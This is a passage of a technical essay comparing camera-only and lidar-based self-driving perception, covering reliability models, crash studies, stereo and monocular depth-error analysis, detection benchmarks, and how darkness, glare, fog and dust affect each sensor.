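Dolgov answered the argument from human driving in his 2026 talk at Y Combinator's Startup School. He granted that cameras can roughly match a human driver, but said that their safety gains level off too early for a car meant to be far safer.

He called the tenfold rise in work for each added nine of reliability an "exponential ladder of nines". A demonstration may need one nine and a driver-assistance product a few, while a driverless car with children in the back needs many more. According to Electrek, he warned developers against choosing the technology that improves fastest at first and assuming it will keep improving at that rate.

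A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a car's failure rate is 1/*E* + *s*, where *E* is the work put into the software and *s* is the share of situations in which the sensors miss something vital, so no software could help. The table compares a car with an *s* of 1 in 10,000 to a car with an *s* of 1 in a million.

| Work (*E*) | Failures per million, weaker sensors | Failures per million, stronger sensors |
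|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,100 | 100,001 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 10,001 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 101 |
| 100,000 | 110 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 101 | 2 |

The two cars are nearly the same until the fourth row. After that, further software improvements help the first car very little. The difference matters at Waymo's scale, which Electrek reports is around half a million paid trips a week. A failure on one trip in 10,000 would mean 50 failures a week, while a failure on one in a million would mean one every two weeks.

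Dolgov did not estimate the model's *s* for cameras, but he gave examples. In a dust storm in Phoenix, Waymo's cameras saw almost nothing while its lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. On unlit streets at night, the lidar showed people climbing over a concrete barrier and children chasing dogs. Another car caught a tree branch that its wipers could not remove, and it drove itself back to the depot using its other sensors.

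These cases support his claim that lidar can exceed human performance, since a human driver would have struggled in most of them too. But Waymo chose them, and they don't show how often such situations arise or how often they would end in a crash. A camera-only car can also slow down or stop when it cannot see, as a careful person would, so some of the failures in the table would be late or abandoned trips instead of collisions. This only works if the car notices that its view is poor before it reaches the pedestrian.

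### A driver who never looks away

Supporters of cameras have a good answer to Dolgov. Human drivers crash mostly for reasons other than the limits of their eyesight, such as fatigue, drinking, phone use and speeding. A computer with only human-level eyesight could be much safer than the drivers it replaced if it could see in all directions and pay constant attention.

For *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, classified the drivers' mistakes in more than 5,000 police-reported crashes. Errors of sensing and perceiving, which include distraction, were the only cause in 23% of crashes, and a drunk, drugged, ill or sleeping driver was involved in another 10%. They estimated that about a third of crashes would disappear if every car were automated and had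 sensors that worked perfectly.

The other two-thirds involved mistakes such as misjudging a gap, driving too fast or steering badly in an emergency. IIHS assumed that automated cars might still make these mistakes unless their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium that includes self-driving companies, thought this too pessimistic. According to Fudzilla, it replied that 72% of the crashes were avoidable once speeding and traffic violations were also counted. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) found that travelling well above the limit made a crash about 13 times as likely.

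So attention alone would cut crashes by about a third, and attention combined with obeying the law might cut them by almost three-quarters. The extra 39 percentage points come from how the car drives, which its maker can change without adding a sensor. The higher figure is close to the 68% reduction that a later IIHS study found for Waymo's cars, although the two studies measure different things. The similarity suggests that much of Waymo's advantage over people could come from patience and attention, and less of it from lidar.

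Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, tested something close to this ideal driver. They simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, with Waymo's software driving one of the vehicles. In 52 of the 91 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, and it avoided every crash just by driving normally. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 20 of those crashes without any emergency manoeuvre, and in three its vehicle was hit from behind and it could do nothing.

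In the remaining 16 emergencies, the researchers compared the software with a model of a human driver who, unlike any real person, is always sober and already looking at the danger.

| | Waymo's software | Attentive human model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies without a collision | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |
| Crashes avoided across all 91 simulations | 84 (92%) | 82 (90%) |

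Both sides can use these results. An attentive driver with human reactions would have avoided nearly as many crashes as Waymo's software did, which supports the argument for cameras. But the software left 7% of the injury risk in the emergencies, less than half the 16% left by the human model, mainly because it responded earlier.

The human model also took over only once the emergency had begun, so its results benefited from the careful driving of Waymo's software up to that point. Its total includes 20 crashes that the software avoided by detecting trouble early, which lidar may have helped it do. Without those 20, the total would still be 62 of 91, or 68%. The simulations also started from crashes that people had caused, so they provide little evidence about mistakes that only a computer would make, such as failing to recognise a trailer.

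### Which target?

Waymo's public standard is "strongly superhuman", but one of its tests uses a different standard. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company compares its software with a model of an attentive human driver in simulated emergencies. Waymo can make the test stricter by giving the model faster reactions, and it combines the result with other criteria before deciding whether the system is safe enough. The test's standard is well above the average driver's performance, but a camera-only car could conceivably meet it.

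There is also a case for accepting a smaller safety gain. Scanlon and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Kalra and Groves, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than people would do more good than waiting for much safer ones. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If every car could be 10% safer than a human driver now, or 90% safer in ten years, waiting would mean 4,000 more deaths a year, or 40,000 over the ten years.

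But suppose choosing the early car means never getting the better one. From the tenth year on, 32,000 more people die each year than if the better car had been chosen, and within 15 months these deaths outnumber those that waiting would have caused. The case for releasing a human-level car early therefore depends on the car improving after release, or on its owners being willing to replace it. If Dolgov is right about the curve, better software alone will not improve a camera-only car enough.

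## How well can cameras measure distance?

A camera-only car has to work out every distance from images. Karpathy said in 2019 that neural networks could learn to do this very accurately. Tesla's case depends on it, because a car that recognises a cyclist but misjudges the distance by ten metres can still hit them. Research since then mostly supports his claim at short range. Within about 50 metres, good camera systems now detect and locate vehicles about as well as some lidar systems, but beyond about 100 metres they fall far behind.

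### From image to distance

In a stereo system, two cameras mounted side by side take a picture at the same moment. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the difference in pixels is its disparity. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *δ* the disparity, the distance is

*Z* = *fB*/*δ*

This calculation is geometric, so it works even for objects the software has never encountered, an advantage that *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) emphasises. But the software has to find the same point in both images, which is hard on the blank side of a trailer or along a row of identical railings.

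A single moving camera can measure distance in a similar way, using the car's travel between frames in place of the gap between two cameras. But cars mostly move forwards, and a point straight ahead then doesn't shift in the image. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 50 metres ahead and two metres to the side shifts by 1.6 pixels when the car advances one metre. The same pedestrian shifts by 12 pixels between the images from two cameras 30 centimetres apart. The method also assumes that the scene is stationary. A car that stays the same distance ahead doesn't move or grow in the image, so its calculated distance is infinite.

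Even one still image contains clues to distance. Distant things look smaller, near things hide far ones, and the edges of a road converge. A network can learn to combine these clues by training on many images with known distances. If it misjudges an object's real height by 5%, its distance estimate will also be off by about 5%, or 2.5 metres at 50 metres. The clues can mislead. Karpathy showed his audience an optical illusion in which converging lines make two identical bars seem to differ in length.

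A zoom lens can also make a distant scene look much like a near one. Liu, Lyu and colleagues explain in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) that many networks therefore estimate only relative depth, which gives the order and proportions of distances but not their values in metres. A car needs those values, and its maker knows the focal length of each camera, which removes one of the unknowns.

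Networks can also learn to predict distance from video without any measured distances. In this self-supervised training, one network predicts the distance of every pixel in a frame, and another predicts how the camera moved between that frame and the next. The training program uses both predictions to reconstruct one frame from the other, then compares it with the real image. Wrong distances put pixels in the wrong places, so reducing the mismatch improves the predicted distances. According to Liu and colleagues, some networks trained this way have matched or beaten networks trained on measured distances.

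Karpathy said that Tesla had reproduced some of this work. He also said that for such a network "the only way to be consistent is to be right", which isn't quite true because video alone doesn't determine scale. If the networks double every distance and the camera's movement, the reconstructed frame stays the same. A car can determine the scale with its speedometer.

### How the error grows

Differentiating the stereo formula gives the effect of a small matching error:

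d*Z*/d*δ* = −*fB*/*δ*² = −*Z*²/(*fB*)

A disparity error of Δ*δ* therefore produces a distance error of about

Δ*Z* ≈ *Z*²·Δ*δ*/(*fB*)

Suppose two cameras are 0.3 metres apart, each with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and the software matches points between their images to within a quarter of a pixel. The table compares this pair with a single-image network that estimates the sizes of objects to within 5%.

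| Distance | Disparity | Stereo error | Single-image error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 60 pixels | 0.04 m | 0.5 m |
| 25 m | 24 pixels | 0.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 50 m | 12 pixels | 1.0 m | 2.5 m |
| 100 m | 6 pixels | 4.2 m | 5.0 m |
| 150 m | 4 pixels | 9.4 m | 7.5 m |
| 200 m | 3 pixels | 16.7 m | 10.0 m |

The stereo error grows with the square of the distance. Past 120 metres, this pair of cameras is less accurate than the network that relies only on the usual sizes of objects. The two cameras also have to stay aligned. If one turns by 0.03 degrees relative to the other, its image shifts by a whole pixel, four times the matching error assumed here.

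A lidar's error hardly depends on distance, because a given timing error shifts the result by the same amount whether the wall is 10 metres away or 150. The error does grow with distance, because distant echoes are weaker and harder to time. *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2018) describes this growth as roughly linear, but it starts from a few centimetres. At 150 metres, the stereo pair's error is nearly 200 times that of a lidar accurate to five centimetres.

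Engineers can reduce the stereo error by moving the cameras farther apart, using more pixels or fitting a longer lens. Doubling *f* or *B* halves the error, but a longer lens narrows the view, and the car's width limits the separation to less than about two metres. Real errors also include mismatches, which the formula ignores. When *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) tested a pair of five-megapixel cameras, the average error stayed below a metre only at distances up to about 20 metres.

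### Pseudo-LiDAR

In 2018, camera-based systems scored far below lidar at locating cars in three dimensions. Wang and colleagues suspected that the data format contributed to the gap, in addition to the more obvious cause, poor depth estimates. Detectors at the time typically added the estimated distances to the image as extra channels, like additional colours. A convolutional network processes small neighbourhoods of pixels together, but in a street scene two adjacent pixels can belong to a cyclist 15 metres away and a wall 60 metres away. Blending their distances produces a distance at which there is no object. Distant cars also cover few pixels, which makes them harder to detect.

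Their remedy was to make camera data look like lidar data:

1. A stereo network estimates the distance of every pixel.
2. Simple geometry converts each pixel and its distance into a point in 3D space.
3. The program discards points more than a metre above the height of a roof-mounted lidar, since a lidar would rarely return them.
4. A detector designed for lidar, retrained on these artificial point clouds, finds the cars.

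Wang and colleagues tested this on KITTI, a set of camera and lidar recordings of driving in Germany, using 3,712 images for training and 3,769 for testing. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the real cars with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least 70%. A box around a car 4.5 metres long fails that test if it is 0.8 metres too near or too far. The stereo pair in the table above reaches that error at about 44 metres.

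The next table gives the scores of one detector, AVOD, on cars of moderate difficulty. The last column gives scores for the boxes as seen from above, ignoring height.

| Input | 3D boxes | Boxes from above |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo depth as image channels | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| The same stereo depth as 3D points | 37.9 | 54.7 |
| Lidar and camera image | 73.5 | 86.5 |

Changing the format closed 47% of the gap to lidar for 3D boxes and 57% for boxes seen from above. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to format, which is right for boxes seen from above but slightly too strong for 3D boxes. A large gap remained in pedestrian detection, which scored 19.4 from stereo and 56.5 from lidar with a different detector and a looser overlap test. However, the images had only 0.4 megapixels, far fewer than images from the cameras on today's cars.

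The best stereo network in these tests was trained on distances measured by lidar. The score for 3D boxes was 27.4 when the team trained the network on 200 labelled stereo pairs, and it reached 37.9 only after they trained it on lidar distances for the 3,712 images.

A follow-up by You, Wang and colleagues (2019), *Pseudo-LiDAR++*, found that much of the remaining error was systematic. The stereo network would detect a car reliably but place the whole car too near or too far. One cause was that its training penalised errors in pixels. On KITTI's cameras, a one-pixel error means 0.1 metres at a distance of five metres but 5.8 metres at 50, so training focused on trivial errors at close range. Penalising errors in metres instead helped.

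The team then added four lidar beams, simulated by discarding most of the data from a 64-beam unit, and used them to correct the distances of the stereo points. With another detector, the stereo system scored 50.1, the four beams alone 53.1, the two together 63.8 and the full lidar 78.9. Four beams are too sparse to show the shape of a car, but the cameras could supply that. The result is hard to use as an argument for removing lidar from cars, because even a very crude lidar improved the camera system by nearly 14 points.

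### Detection scores by sensor

The usual benchmark is now nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The car that recorded them had six cameras and a 32-beam lidar, as *LiteFusion* (2025) describes. Its main score, mean average precision (mAP), counts an object as found if the predicted centre is close enough to the true one, and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A second score, NDS, also takes account of errors in size, orientation and speed. Some results on the validation set, as papers from 2026 report them:

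| Detector | Sensors | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT-Fusion | cameras and radar | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.6% | 66.8% |
| CenterPoint with a camera check | lidar and cameras | 63.0% | 68.5% |
| Fusion4CA | lidar and cameras | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The first row comes from *RLG-TPV* (2026) and the last from *Fusion4CA* (2026). The middle two are from *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), which started with an established lidar detector and lowered its confidence in any object that an image model could not find in the camera picture. That raised mAP by 3.4 points without any training on labelled driving data, while a system trained to combine the two sensors gained 7.4. These gains come from recognition, since the lidar had already measured the distances. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) compared the best three detectors of each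 kind (fused, lidar-only and camera-only) and also found a clear separation between the kinds.

The ranking is a limited guide to how the sensors compare. CRT-Fusion used a small image network and pictures shrunk to 256 by 704 pixels, an eighth of their original size. StreamPETR, a camera-only detector from 2023, used a much larger image network and scored 62.0% mAP and 67.6% NDS on the test set, about the same as CenterPoint. The lidar on the nuScenes car was also weak, returning about 35,000 points per sweep, while the sensors used for one 2026 data set return over 900,000.

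Some camera scores also benefit from information that a moving car wouldn't have. *Foundation4D* (2026), a camera-only model for both detection and 3D reconstruction, processes eight frames at a time, taken half a second apart, so for the earliest frame it can use images from up to 3.5 seconds later. That is useful for analysing recordings, but a moving car can't wait that long to locate a pedestrian.

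The ordinary measure on the Waymo Open Dataset, another standard benchmark, treats a correctly recognised car in slightly the wrong place as a miss. Camera detectors were finding cars but placing them imprecisely, so for a camera-only contest in 2022, Waymo adopted a measure that tolerates distance errors of up to 10%. Waymo researchers found that with this tolerance, the best camera detectors could outscore popular lidar detectors.

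### Beyond 100 metres

nuScenes hides the cameras' main weakness because it tests them mostly at short range. *Foundation4D* and the earlier detectors it compares itself with, for example, cover only about 51 metres in each direction. Two data sets from 2026 extend much farther.

Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026), in *TruckDrive*, fitted a semi-truck with ten lidars, ten radars and at least 11 eight-megapixel cameras, and recorded it mostly on American highways. At 120 kilometres per hour, a loaded truck needs 150 to 200 metres to stop. The team trained three existing detectors on the recordings and scored them by distance:

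| Detector | Sensors | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far3D | cameras | 35.5% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| TransFusion-L | lidar | 30.1% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| BEVFusion | lidar and cameras | 32.3% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

Within 50 metres the camera system did best. Beyond 150 metres it found almost nothing, while the lidar system did as well as it had at medium range. Neither score is good enough for driving.

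The distant vehicles were still visible in the images. When the task was only to draw a box around each object in the picture, without estimating its distance, the best network scored 63.9% within 50 metres and 43.2% between 150 and 250 metres. That is a decline of about a third, compared with 99% for placing objects in 3D.

Part of that decline comes from limited computing power. To fit the models into memory, Ghilotti and colleagues shrank the camera images to a third of their width and height. A car 1.5 metres tall and 200 metres away is about 30 pixels high at full resolution and about ten after shrinking. Faster chips could recover some of the loss. Most of the team works at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the low scores for every sensor support its case that highway driving needs new methods.

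Much of the recent progress in depth estimation comes from general models, which learn from millions of varied images and then work on scenes and cameras that were not in their training data. *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, which takes any number of images, from a single photograph to a whole video. For each pixel, it predicts a distance and the direction of the line of sight, which together give a 3D model of the scene and the position of every camera. On the team's own benchmark, its geometry was 23.6% more accurate than the previous best model's.

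Such results can make cameras look better at measuring distance than they are. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Depth Anything 3 had an average error of about 7% on KITTI, and the best models had errors of about 5% or less. But before scoring each image, the researchers scaled and shifted the predicted distances to fit the true ones as closely as possible. That is a fair way to compare the shapes of scenes, but a car on the road has no true distances with which to correct its predictions.

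In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues tested general models without this help. They recorded three German cities with lidars that reach beyond 400 metres and checked the models' estimates against the lidar distances. None of the models had trained on these recordings. The table shows the share of pixels for which the estimate was within about 25% of the lidar distance.

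| Model | Input | 0–100 m | 100–200 m | Over 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapAnything | one image | 81.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| Depth Anything 3 | one image | 51.1% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| UniDAC | one image | 23.4% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| FoundationStereo | stereo pair | 96.0% | 83.1% | 75.8% |

The single-image models underestimated long distances. Beyond 200 metres, MapAnything's average error was 78%, which would make a truck 250 metres away appear to be about 55 metres away. A car relying on that estimate would brake unnecessarily, which is safer than failing to brake when needed but still dangerous on a highway. Stereo was much more accurate, though even FoundationStereo's error exceeded the 25% limit for a quarter of the most distant pixels.

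These models performed badly partly because their training data contained few distant measurements. The TruckDrive results suggest that adding such measurements helps considerably. After training on TruckDrive's long-range lidar measurements, the single-image model UniDepthV2 had an average error of 28 metres between 150 and 250 metres, or roughly 14% of the distance. A stereo model, BridgeDepth, was off by 20 metres. Both errors are far smaller than those of the general models in Germany, although the roads and cameras were different. They are still hundreds of times larger than a lidar's error.

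These errors matter more at higher speeds. In the Tempe crash, Uber's car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour, and at that distance a good stereo pair is accurate to within a metre. A city robotaxi can probably drive safely with such errors, but on a highway it has to react to things much farther away.

Working out speed from distance is harder still. Suppose the car measures the distance to a stopped truck twice, half a second apart. If each reading can be off by five centimetres, the speed estimate will typically be off by 0.14 metres per second. With the stereo pair's error at 150 metres, the estimate will be off by more than 26 metres per second, making it useless. Averaging over many frames reduces the error but takes time.

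But a camera-only car can work out when it will hit something without knowing how far away it is. An object's image grows as the car approaches, and dividing the image's size by its rate of growth gives the time to impact. With the same 2,000-pixel camera, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 24 pixels wide at 150 metres. If the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, the image widens by 1.7 pixels in half a second. Measuring each width to within a quarter of a pixel gives the time to impact to within about 20%, which is accurate enough to start slowing down. The scores above don't measure this ability, so they somewhat understate how well a camera-only car could drive.

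### Bird's-eye view and unnamed objects

A car with eight cameras needs to combine their images into one description of its surroundings. Most recent systems use a bird's-eye view, a grid seen from above in which each cell represents a patch of ground. *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of building this grid from the images. In one, the network estimates how likely each pixel is to be at each of many distances, then spreads the pixel's information over the matching cells. A pixel that is probably at 30 metres but may be at 35 contributes to the cells at both distances. In the other, the network starts from the grid and learns where in the images to look for information about each cell.

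Like Pseudo-LiDAR, the grid gives a near car and a far car the same size and puts things next to each other only if they are close in the real world. It also makes lidar and radar easy to add, since their readings already have positions. But doubling the range quadruples the number of cells, so a longer range requires coarser cells. When Ghilotti and colleagues fitted an area 250 metres square into a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each cell was 1.25 metres wide, which they judged too coarse for useful planning. Lidar systems that use such grids have the same limit.

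An occupancy network extends the grid upwards, dividing the space around the car into small blocks. It predicts whether each block is filled, and often what fills it and how that object is moving. Tesla presented a camera-only version in 2022. This approach addresses the weakness that the Williston crash exposed, where a car ignores anything its software cannot classify, because the network can predict that a trailer across the road fills certain blocks without identifying it as a trailer.

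Occupancy networks can in principle detect objects that no training label names, because they are trained to label space as filled, whatever fills it. Whether a camera-based network does so reliably depends on how it estimates distance. Stereo and motion work on unfamiliar objects if the surface has enough detail to match between images. Clues from a single image depend on training data, so a network that was never trained on overturned trucks may misjudge one's size and distance. The blank side of a trailer is hard for both approaches because it has little detail to match and is less familiar than the back. A lidar measures the distance to it without relying on surface detail or familiarity.

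Tesla has shown videos of its occupancy network working, but the videos don't reveal how often it misses something. Gong and colleagues list objects outside the training categories among the field's unsolved problems.

### Lidar as a teacher

Researchers usually create the training labels for occupancy networks by combining many lidar sweeps of the same scene. Lidar also supplied the distances for most of the outdoor data sets in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Many camera-only networks have therefore learned from lidar, even if they never use it on the road.

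Tesla's vision network learned from the cars' forward radar in the same way. Software attached each radar distance to the matching vehicle in the camera image, so no human had to guess distances for the labels. Karpathy said the network learned the sizes of different vehicles and could use them to work out distance. Two years later, Tesla began removing the radar from its cars.

Tesla has also bought lidar. Luminar, a lidar maker, told its investors in May 2024 that Tesla had been its largest lidar customer in the first quarter, accounting for more than 10% of Luminar's revenue. That comes to over $2 million, far too little to equip the cars Tesla sells but enough for a test fleet. Photographers have also photographed Tesla test cars with lidars on their roofs. Tesla probably uses the lidars to check the distances that its cameras estimate, and perhaps also to train its networks, but the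 sales figures don't show how they are used.

Training a camera network on measurements from a range sensor can correct systematic errors, such as the misplaced cars in the Pseudo-LiDAR tests, and can help the network learn the usual size of a bus. But training can't add detail that the images lack, as when a distant car covers only ten pixels. It also helps little at distances the sensor seldom measures, which is one reason the general models did so badly beyond 100 metres.

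The distance labels used for training can come from another model as well as from lidar. Because real measurements are often patchy or noisy, Lin and colleagues first trained a model entirely on computer-generated scenes, where every distance is known exactly. They then used that model to label real images for Depth Anything 3, but adjusted its labels to fit measured distances wherever they had them. A model like *Foundation4D*, which uses later frames to interpret earlier ones, could also label recordings for a network that has to work in real time.

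Karpathy's objection that lidar lets a car drive without solving the vision problem mostly doesn't apply when lidar is used only for training. A camera-only car trained on lidar distances still has to solve that problem on every trip, and the lidar only helped it learn faster. Lidar is a useful shortcut in this case, and Tesla was using radar in the same way when Karpathy was warning others about lidar.

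It also weakens the claim that lidar holds vision back. Every Waymo car carries both cameras and lidar, so each trip can produce images labelled with measured distances. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2018 that cars with lidar could continuously train the vision systems of cheaper cars without it. Companies that kept lidar may be among the best placed to tell whether cameras have become accurate enough to replace it.

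## Where does each sensor fail?

The distance measurements described so far came mostly from clean sensors in clear air. Robotaxis also have to drive at night, into a low sun, and through fog, rain, snow and dust. Cameras work poorly in more of these conditions than lidar, and radar works poorly in the fewest. But lidar does little better than a camera in thick fog, and it has weaknesses that cameras don't have.

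| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | noisy image, dark objects blend into the road | works as well as by day | no effect |
| Low sun | stray light washes out the image | more noise, shorter range | no effect |
| Fog and dust | contrast fades with distance | echoes fade, particles cause false points | almost no effect |
| Heavy rain | drops on the lens, reflections on the road | false points from spray, weak echoes from wet surfaces | somewhat shorter range |
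| Falling snow | flakes hide objects | false points, hidden objects | little effect |
| Dirt on the sensor | blurs or blocks part of the view | weakens echoes | thick or wet layers weaken echoes |

### Darkness

A camera pixel counts photons during an exposure. Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages *N* varies by about √*N* from frame to frame. Suppose a grey kitten reflects 10% more light than the tarmac around it. If each pixel collects 10,000 photons from the road, the kitten adds 1,000 and the random variation is only 100, so the kitten stands out. If each pixel collects 100 photons, the kitten adds ten and the variation is also ten, so no single pixel reveals it. Software can still find the kitten by adding pixels together. If the kitten covers 100 pixels, their total shows it as clearly as one pixel did in the brighter scene.

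Headlights help most at short range because their light weakens with the square of the distance. An animal twice as far away gets a quarter of the light and covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera collects about a sixteenth as much light from it.

Musk said Tesla limits its robotaxi hours in Austin because of this problem. In early October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Musk wrote that the main remaining task was not to run over pets, "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, noted that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025, and took the limit as evidence that Tesla needs lidar. The comparison with 2025 is not quite fair, because the first cars carried safety monitors.

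Musk's explanation also doesn't account for why the cars could drive at 10:30 p.m. but not at 11:30 p.m., unless the streets are darker or have more animals on them later at night. The sun sets in Austin at about 7:15 p.m. in early October, so the cars were already driving in the dark for more than two hours every evening. Tesla evidently trusts its cameras to detect people and vehicles at night, though pets may be the hardest remaining case.

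Musk told an X user who questioned the cameras that they can work well in the dark if AI analyses the photon counts, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026). The arithmetic above partly supports him. Software that works from the raw counts can use faint differences that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't add photons that never reached the lens. According to the same article, Tesla's own manual for the Cybercab warns that unlit or poorly lit roads limit what the cameras can provide.

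A lidar supplies its own light, so the kitten's colour matters less than its size. With pulses 0.2 degrees apart, a kitten 30 centimetres long and 20 high returns about 12 points at 20 metres but only two at 50. Two points just above the road surface are easy to dismiss as noise. Cars with lidar also hit animals. IT之家 mentions a Waymo that killed a nine-year-old tabby called Kit-Kat late one night in 2025. It also mentions a Tesla robotaxi that struck a dog in Austin that September. The dog had run into the road and seemed unhurt. A car can detect an animal and still hit it if the animal moves too late for the car to stop.

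### Night braking tests

Tests of automatic braking provide some evidence that cameras can detect pedestrians at night. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, includes pedestrian tests in the dark, and in 2025 it gave the camera-only Model Y five stars. The rating combines many tests, so it doesn't show that the car performed perfectly at night. In the United States, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule adopted in 2024, requires new light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians and other vehicles. Its pedestrian tests cover both daylight and darkness, and carmakers can choose which sensors to use.

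NHTSA gave Tesla a more widely reported success in May 2026. In *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle to...*, the agency said that Model Ys built on or after November 12, 2025 had passed four tests that were new to its car ratings:

- automatic braking for pedestrians
- lane keeping assistance
- blind spot warning
- blind spot intervention, in which the car acts to prevent a collision with a vehicle in the blind spot

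The car also passed the four older tests, which cover forward collision warning, lane departure warning, automatic braking for an imminent crash, and extra braking force when the driver brakes too gently. NHTSA didn't say in the announcement whether any of the pedestrian tests took place in the dark. Being first to pass doesn't mean other models had failed.

Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA's new ADAS tests* called the result real progress but noted that the tests cover basic functions. They apply to driver assistance, where a human is still watching the road. Only one of the eight tests involves pedestrians, and none measures how well a car handles fog, blinding sun or a small grey animal.

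Pedestrian braking tests also suit cameras because they take place at short range, and camera systems work best within 50 metres. A car braking at seven metres per second squared needs about nine metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 29 metres from 45 miles per hour, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. A pass is good evidence that a camera can detect an adult in the headlights in time to brake on a city street, which is most of what a slow urban robotaxi has to do at night.

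### Low sun

When the sun shines into a camera, light scatters inside the lens and off any dirt on the glass, and spreads over the whole image. Suppose a truck is 50% brighter than the road behind it. If stray light adds nine times the road's brightness to every pixel, the truck appears only 5% brighter than the road. Pixels that point almost straight at the sun may saturate and record nothing about what lies in that direction.

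On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said its "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare. Working from raw counts can help a great deal. If the road gives 1,000 photons per pixel and a truck gives 1,500, the difference is 500, about 16 times the random variation in the road's count. Stray light that adds 9,000 photons per pixel raises the variation to 100 but leaves the difference at 500, which is still five times the variation. An image processed for human viewing might compress that difference until it disappeared. But the method can't help where pixels have filled up, and the sun is often low over the road ahead.

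Sunlight also affects lidar, because it contains the infrared wavelengths that lidars use. A filter blocks most of the other wavelengths, but some sunlight still reaches the detector, where it can hide weak echoes or produce false points. A lidar facing the sun therefore loses some range in that direction. Sunlight doesn't disturb radar, which uses wavelengths thousands of times longer.

### Fog

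Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. The share that gets through falls exponentially with distance *d*, as e^(−*αd*), where *α* depends on how dense the fog is. Researchers usually describe fog by its visibility, the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its clear-air contrast, so *α* is about three divided by the visibility. *FogDrive* (2026), a computer-generated data set for testing perception, uses fogs with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

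Lidar light has to cross the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back, so the fog reduces its echo by e^(−2*αd*). Even in clear air, the echo weakens with the square of the distance. Combining the two gives a rough range for a lidar that can just detect a pale wall 300 metres away in clear air:

| Visibility | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar echo left at 50 m | Lidar's range |
|---|---|---|---|
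| 165 m | 40% | 16% | 76 m |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 56 m |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 36 m |

The calculation assumes that infrared light fades as fast as visible light, which is roughly true because fog droplets are larger than both wavelengths. In the densest of the three fogs, the lidar's range falls by almost 90%, to less than the visibility. Camera software may need more contrast than the 5% used to define visibility. If it needs 20%, it loses objects at about 27 metres in that fog, and the lidar detects them from slightly farther away. So by day the two sensors fail at similar distances. Lidar's advantage is larger at night, when a camera depends on headlights, whose light, like the lidar's, has to cross the fog twice and also lights up the droplets right in front of the car.

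Those nearby droplets also interfere with lidar, because they send back echoes that arrive before the echo from a car behind them and can be stronger. A conventional lidar looks for peaks in the returning signal, keeps one or a few, and discards the rest. *Fog-FWL* (2026) recorded the complete returning signal in 7,527 real frames of fog and found that ordinary peak detection discards most of the returns from objects when the fog is dense. Better software could therefore recover objects that today's lidars miss, but the project has not yet published results showing how many or extended its recordings to natural fog.

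Fog barely affects radar. Its droplets are between 1 and 40 thousandths of a millimetre across, and radar's four-millimetre waves pass such small particles almost without scattering. *FogDrive* therefore leaves its radar data unchanged in fog. The physics justifies this choice, but a system tested on that data will do well with radar in fog partly because the data set was built on the assumption that fog doesn't affect radar.

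### Dust

Airborne dust scatters light much as fog does. In the Phoenix dust storm reported by Carscoops, Waymo's lidar picked out a pedestrian when its cameras could barely see anything. The lidar may have done better because it measures when light returns. A camera pixel adds together all the light arriving from one direction, whether it comes from the pedestrian or the dust in between. A lidar can separate the two because the echo from the dust arrives earlier.

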